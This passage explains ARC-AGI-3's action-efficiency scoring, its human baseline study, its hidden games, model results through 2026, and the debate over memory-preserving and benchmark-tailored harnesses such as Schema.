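Level score:        S_l = min( 1.15, (h_l / a_l)² )

Environment score:  E = min(  (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n),
                              (1·S_1 + 2·S_2 + … + n·S_n) / (1 + 2 + … + n)  )

Total score:        T = average of E over all environments
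```

The symbols have these meanings:

- l is the number of a level, n is how many levels the game has, and k is how many the player completed.
- a_l is the number of actions the player took to complete level l.
- h_l is the human baseline for that level.
- S_l is zero for any level the player did not complete.

Suppose ten people try a level and seven complete it, in 14, 18, 19, 24, 31, 40 and 66 actions. The baseline is the median of these seven counts, 24. If an even number of people complete the level, the baseline is the higher of the two middle counts. A model that takes 30 actions scores (24/30)², or 64%. Because the ratio is squared, a model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% rather than 50%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%.

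A player who beats the baseline can score up to 115% on a level, which can make up for a poor result on another. (The formula printed in the paper applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the text of the paper and ARC Prize's announcement both give 115%.) Later levels count for more, since level 2 has twice the weight of level 1 and so on. Here is the result for a game with six levels:

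| Level | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 8 | 115% | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2 |
| 3 | 24 | 30 | 64% | 3 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 4 |
| 5 | 40 | not completed | 0% | 5 |
| 6 | 50 | not reached | 0% | 6 |

The weighted average is 6.07/21, or 28.9%, although the model completed two thirds of the levels. The first fraction in the formula for E limits the score to the weighted share of levels completed, here 10/21 or 47.6%, so a model cannot make up for unfinished levels by playing the early ones very well.

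To save money, the Foundation stops a model that has used five times as many actions as the human baseline on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, since completing the level after that would earn less than 4%. But if stopping a model ends its game, the model also can't play later levels, which have more weight and which it might have completed efficiently.

RHAE counts only actions that affect the game. A model can reason for an hour or run a thousand calculations between two moves without lowering its score, just as solvers of the grid tasks could consider any number of candidate answers before submitting two. RHAE therefore limits how much a player can learn from the game by trial and error.

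The count also combines the actions used to learn the rules with those used to carry out a plan. Suppose the baseline for a level is 30 actions, of which the median person used 10 to work out the rules and 20 to reach the goal. A model that uses 18 actions to work out the rules and then takes the shortest route to the goal, in 12, also scores 100%. It planned better than the person but learned more slowly, and Chollet's 2019 proposal was meant to measure learning. The Foundation estimates how few actions a player needs to complete a game once they know the rules, but it doesn't use this estimate in the score.

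### The people behind the baseline

The Foundation tested members of the public three days a week at a centre in San Francisco. The paper reports 486 participants, while ARC Prize's account of the same study reports 458, and neither explains the difference. Each person received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they completed. The organisers did not mention ARC Prize or AI to participants.

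To measure first-time play, the organisers let each person attempt a game only once. Participants could restart the level they were on but could not return to a level they had completed. Staff asked them to finish after 20 minutes, and they had to stop after 30. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

Each game was new to the participants, but the format became familiar as they played. A typical participant played about nine games in a session, so by the last one they knew that opening levels are easy and that testing the controls is useful. Adults may also have learned from video games what a level is, or that a player may have several lives, as in ls20. The designers avoided close similarities to existing games but could not remove all such conventions.

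The baseline describes typical play by people who completed a level, because the calculation leaves out everyone who failed. In the example with ten people, the person with the median action count among the seven finishers scores 100%. The average score of all ten is about 55%, counting the three who failed as zero.

According to ARC Prize, people completed 145 of 342 recorded plays (42%) across the 25 public games. All ten people who tried r11l completed it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. By that estimate, a model that scores 100% is far better than the average tester, and one that scores 40% is only slightly worse.

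Even the figure of 48% may be a little high for people in general, because the Foundation left out participants who rushed through games with little effort and did not count plays of 30 actions or fewer as attempts. These rules may have excluded some people who were confused by the games as well as some who were lazy.

ARC Prize originally used a stricter baseline, the second-lowest human action count for each level. In the example, this would be 18 actions, which would reduce the model's score from 64% to 36%. ARC Prize changed the baseline in April 2026 because, on at least one level, an unlucky early choice could prevent someone from matching the best players, however well that person played afterwards.

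### Hidden games unlike the public ones

ARC-AGI-2 has 1,120 public tasks, most of them for training, and 240 hidden ones. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, divided equally between a semi-private and a private set. The hidden games must still be unknown to the system and its developers. Developers no longer get a training set, because the public games are only meant to show people the format.

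The Foundation also made the hidden games harder than the public ones for both people and machines. The hidden games cover a wider range of mechanics and share few of them with the public games. In the invented game, for example, crossing a patch changes the square's colour. If that game were public, the designers would try not to build many hidden games around changing colours.

The hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 are designed to differ from the public ones because the Foundation believes that models overfitted to the earlier versions, whose hidden tasks resembled the public ones. Training a model on millions of imitations of the 25 public games should therefore mostly make it better at games like those.

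The drawback is that a gap between public and hidden scores becomes harder to interpret. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. The hidden games may have been harder, or the model may have met material about the public ones. Results from people on both sets would help to separate these explanations, but ARC Prize has released the detailed human data only for the public games. (Its testing policy, oddly, expects higher scores on the semi-private set than on the public one.)

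### Scores from launch to December 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model on the semi-private games was Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which scored 0.5%. Much simpler programs had done better in a preview competition the previous summer, which used three hidden games. The winner, from Tufa Labs, scored 12.58% with a small neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the screen. The Foundation describes this as a form of search, which tries as many actions as possible to find a winning combination. The two results are not closely comparable because there were so few games, but search evidently earned some credit despite the penalty for wasted actions.

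Scores then rose from under 1% to 100% in eight months:

| Model | Date | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

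ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 100.00% for GPT-6.2 Astra without naming the harness. Faisal gives the standard-harness scores that the Foundation released in December, so the 97.72% presumably comes from the adapter.

On the same harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. When Astra appeared, many people instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. According to ARC Prize, Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels.

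Scores on the grid tasks did not predict ARC-AGI-3 scores well. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon scored 92.5% and 91.3% on ARC-AGI-2, but 7.8% and 49.8% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness. At least for these models, finding a rule from complete examples is apparently a different skill from finding one by acting.

The Kaggle competition on ARC-AGI-3 allows systems built specifically for the benchmark but limits the hardware they can run on. Tufa Labs won in December with 72.56%. ARC Prize says an earlier entry from the team used a small open model that played the games by writing and running Python code.

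### What the two harnesses do

A game can take hundreds of moves, and the harness sends the model a new request for each one. The model retains nothing between requests, so its only information about the game so far is what the harness includes in each request.

The standard harness sends the model a record of earlier moves and the model's own replies, in which it can leave notes for itself. The harness discards the private reasoning the model writes before each reply. In July, it also dropped the oldest part of the record once the total passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold about 42 screens. People need about 50 actions for the sixth level of the public game vc33, and by then a model would no longer see how the level began.

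The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. It sends the model's reasoning back to the model with the next request, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. When the conversation gets too long, the adapter condenses it (a process called compaction) instead of deleting the oldest part.

OpenAI argues that the standard harness made its models look less able than they are. OpenAI trains them to keep their earlier reasoning, and its own products let them do so. Without that reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at every move, because it could see its past actions but not the plan behind them. When OpenAI turned on both memory features, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as much text. OpenAI concluded that a benchmark always tests choices about the software around a model as well as the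 model itself.

ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder. In September it began publishing both results, explaining that they "answer different evaluation questions". The standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the memory its maker designed for it.

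The results for GPT-6 Astra support much of OpenAI's argument. With the standard harness, reducing the model's reasoning effort from the maximum to medium lowered its score from 62.7% to 38.6%. With the adapter, the same reduction lowered the score only from 98.6% to 98.4%, and TNW reports that it was still 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none". In the standard harness, the model probably used most of the extra reasoning to recover what it had already worked out. The best run with the adapter also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 for the best standard run.

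The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the participants in San Francisco remembered what they had been thinking one move earlier. Taking this memory away from a model tests how well it can write notes to use on later moves, a real skill that the human study didn't measure.

The adapter is less suitable for comparing models, since a difference in scores may come from the memory features rather than the models. But the standard harness isn't neutral either if some companies train their models to rely on retained reasoning and others don't. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness and trails it by two with the adapter. Publishing only one of these results would mislead readers about which model plays better.

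### Preparation inside a harness

Memory features contain nothing about the games, but a harness can also contain a method for playing them. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe a harness called Schema that works roughly like this:

1. The model identifies objects and other features on the screen that it should keep track of.
2. It writes a program that predicts how each action will change them.
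3. The harness checks these predictions against everything that has happened in the game, and the model corrects the program where they fail.
4. The model plans its moves inside the program, then makes them in the real game.

With the Schema harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.3% in the official harness. Two Claude models together scored about 99% with Schema. For both results, Schema replayed any game with a score below 80 using a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, while the human participants had only one attempt. Schema's developers could also study the public games while designing it.

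Unlike the program that replays human moves, Schema contains no solution to any particular game. But it tells the model how to approach an unknown game, which the human participants had to work out for themselves. It also lets the model test plans inside a program without using any actions, whereas the participants had to do this in their heads. Schema therefore prepares the model for this type of test, and the official leaderboard is meant to exclude such preparation. Noqta reports that Chollet objects to harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark", which does not rule out general-purpose settings like OpenAI's.

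That line is easier to apply to harnesses than to models. The Foundation expects the best ideas from harnesses to be built into models, as happened with step-by-step reasoning. This may have happened again within months. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track them and plan its moves, which resembles what Schema instructed earlier models to do. If Astra learned this approach from general training, it is part of the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. If OpenAI trained Astra on thousands of similar games, the preparation has only moved from the harness into the model, where outsiders cannot see it.

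Researchers can look for such preparation by testing models on other unfamiliar games. The Decoder describes results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Claude Opus 5 improved greatly over Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-3 but much less on Witness. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it scored lower than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

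Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of this type, though Witness cannot show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results do not rule out a broader improvement in reasoning, and that a puzzle with familiar mechanics may not test novelty at all. A model that knows the rules before its first move does not need to explore, and RHAE would record this as very efficient learning.
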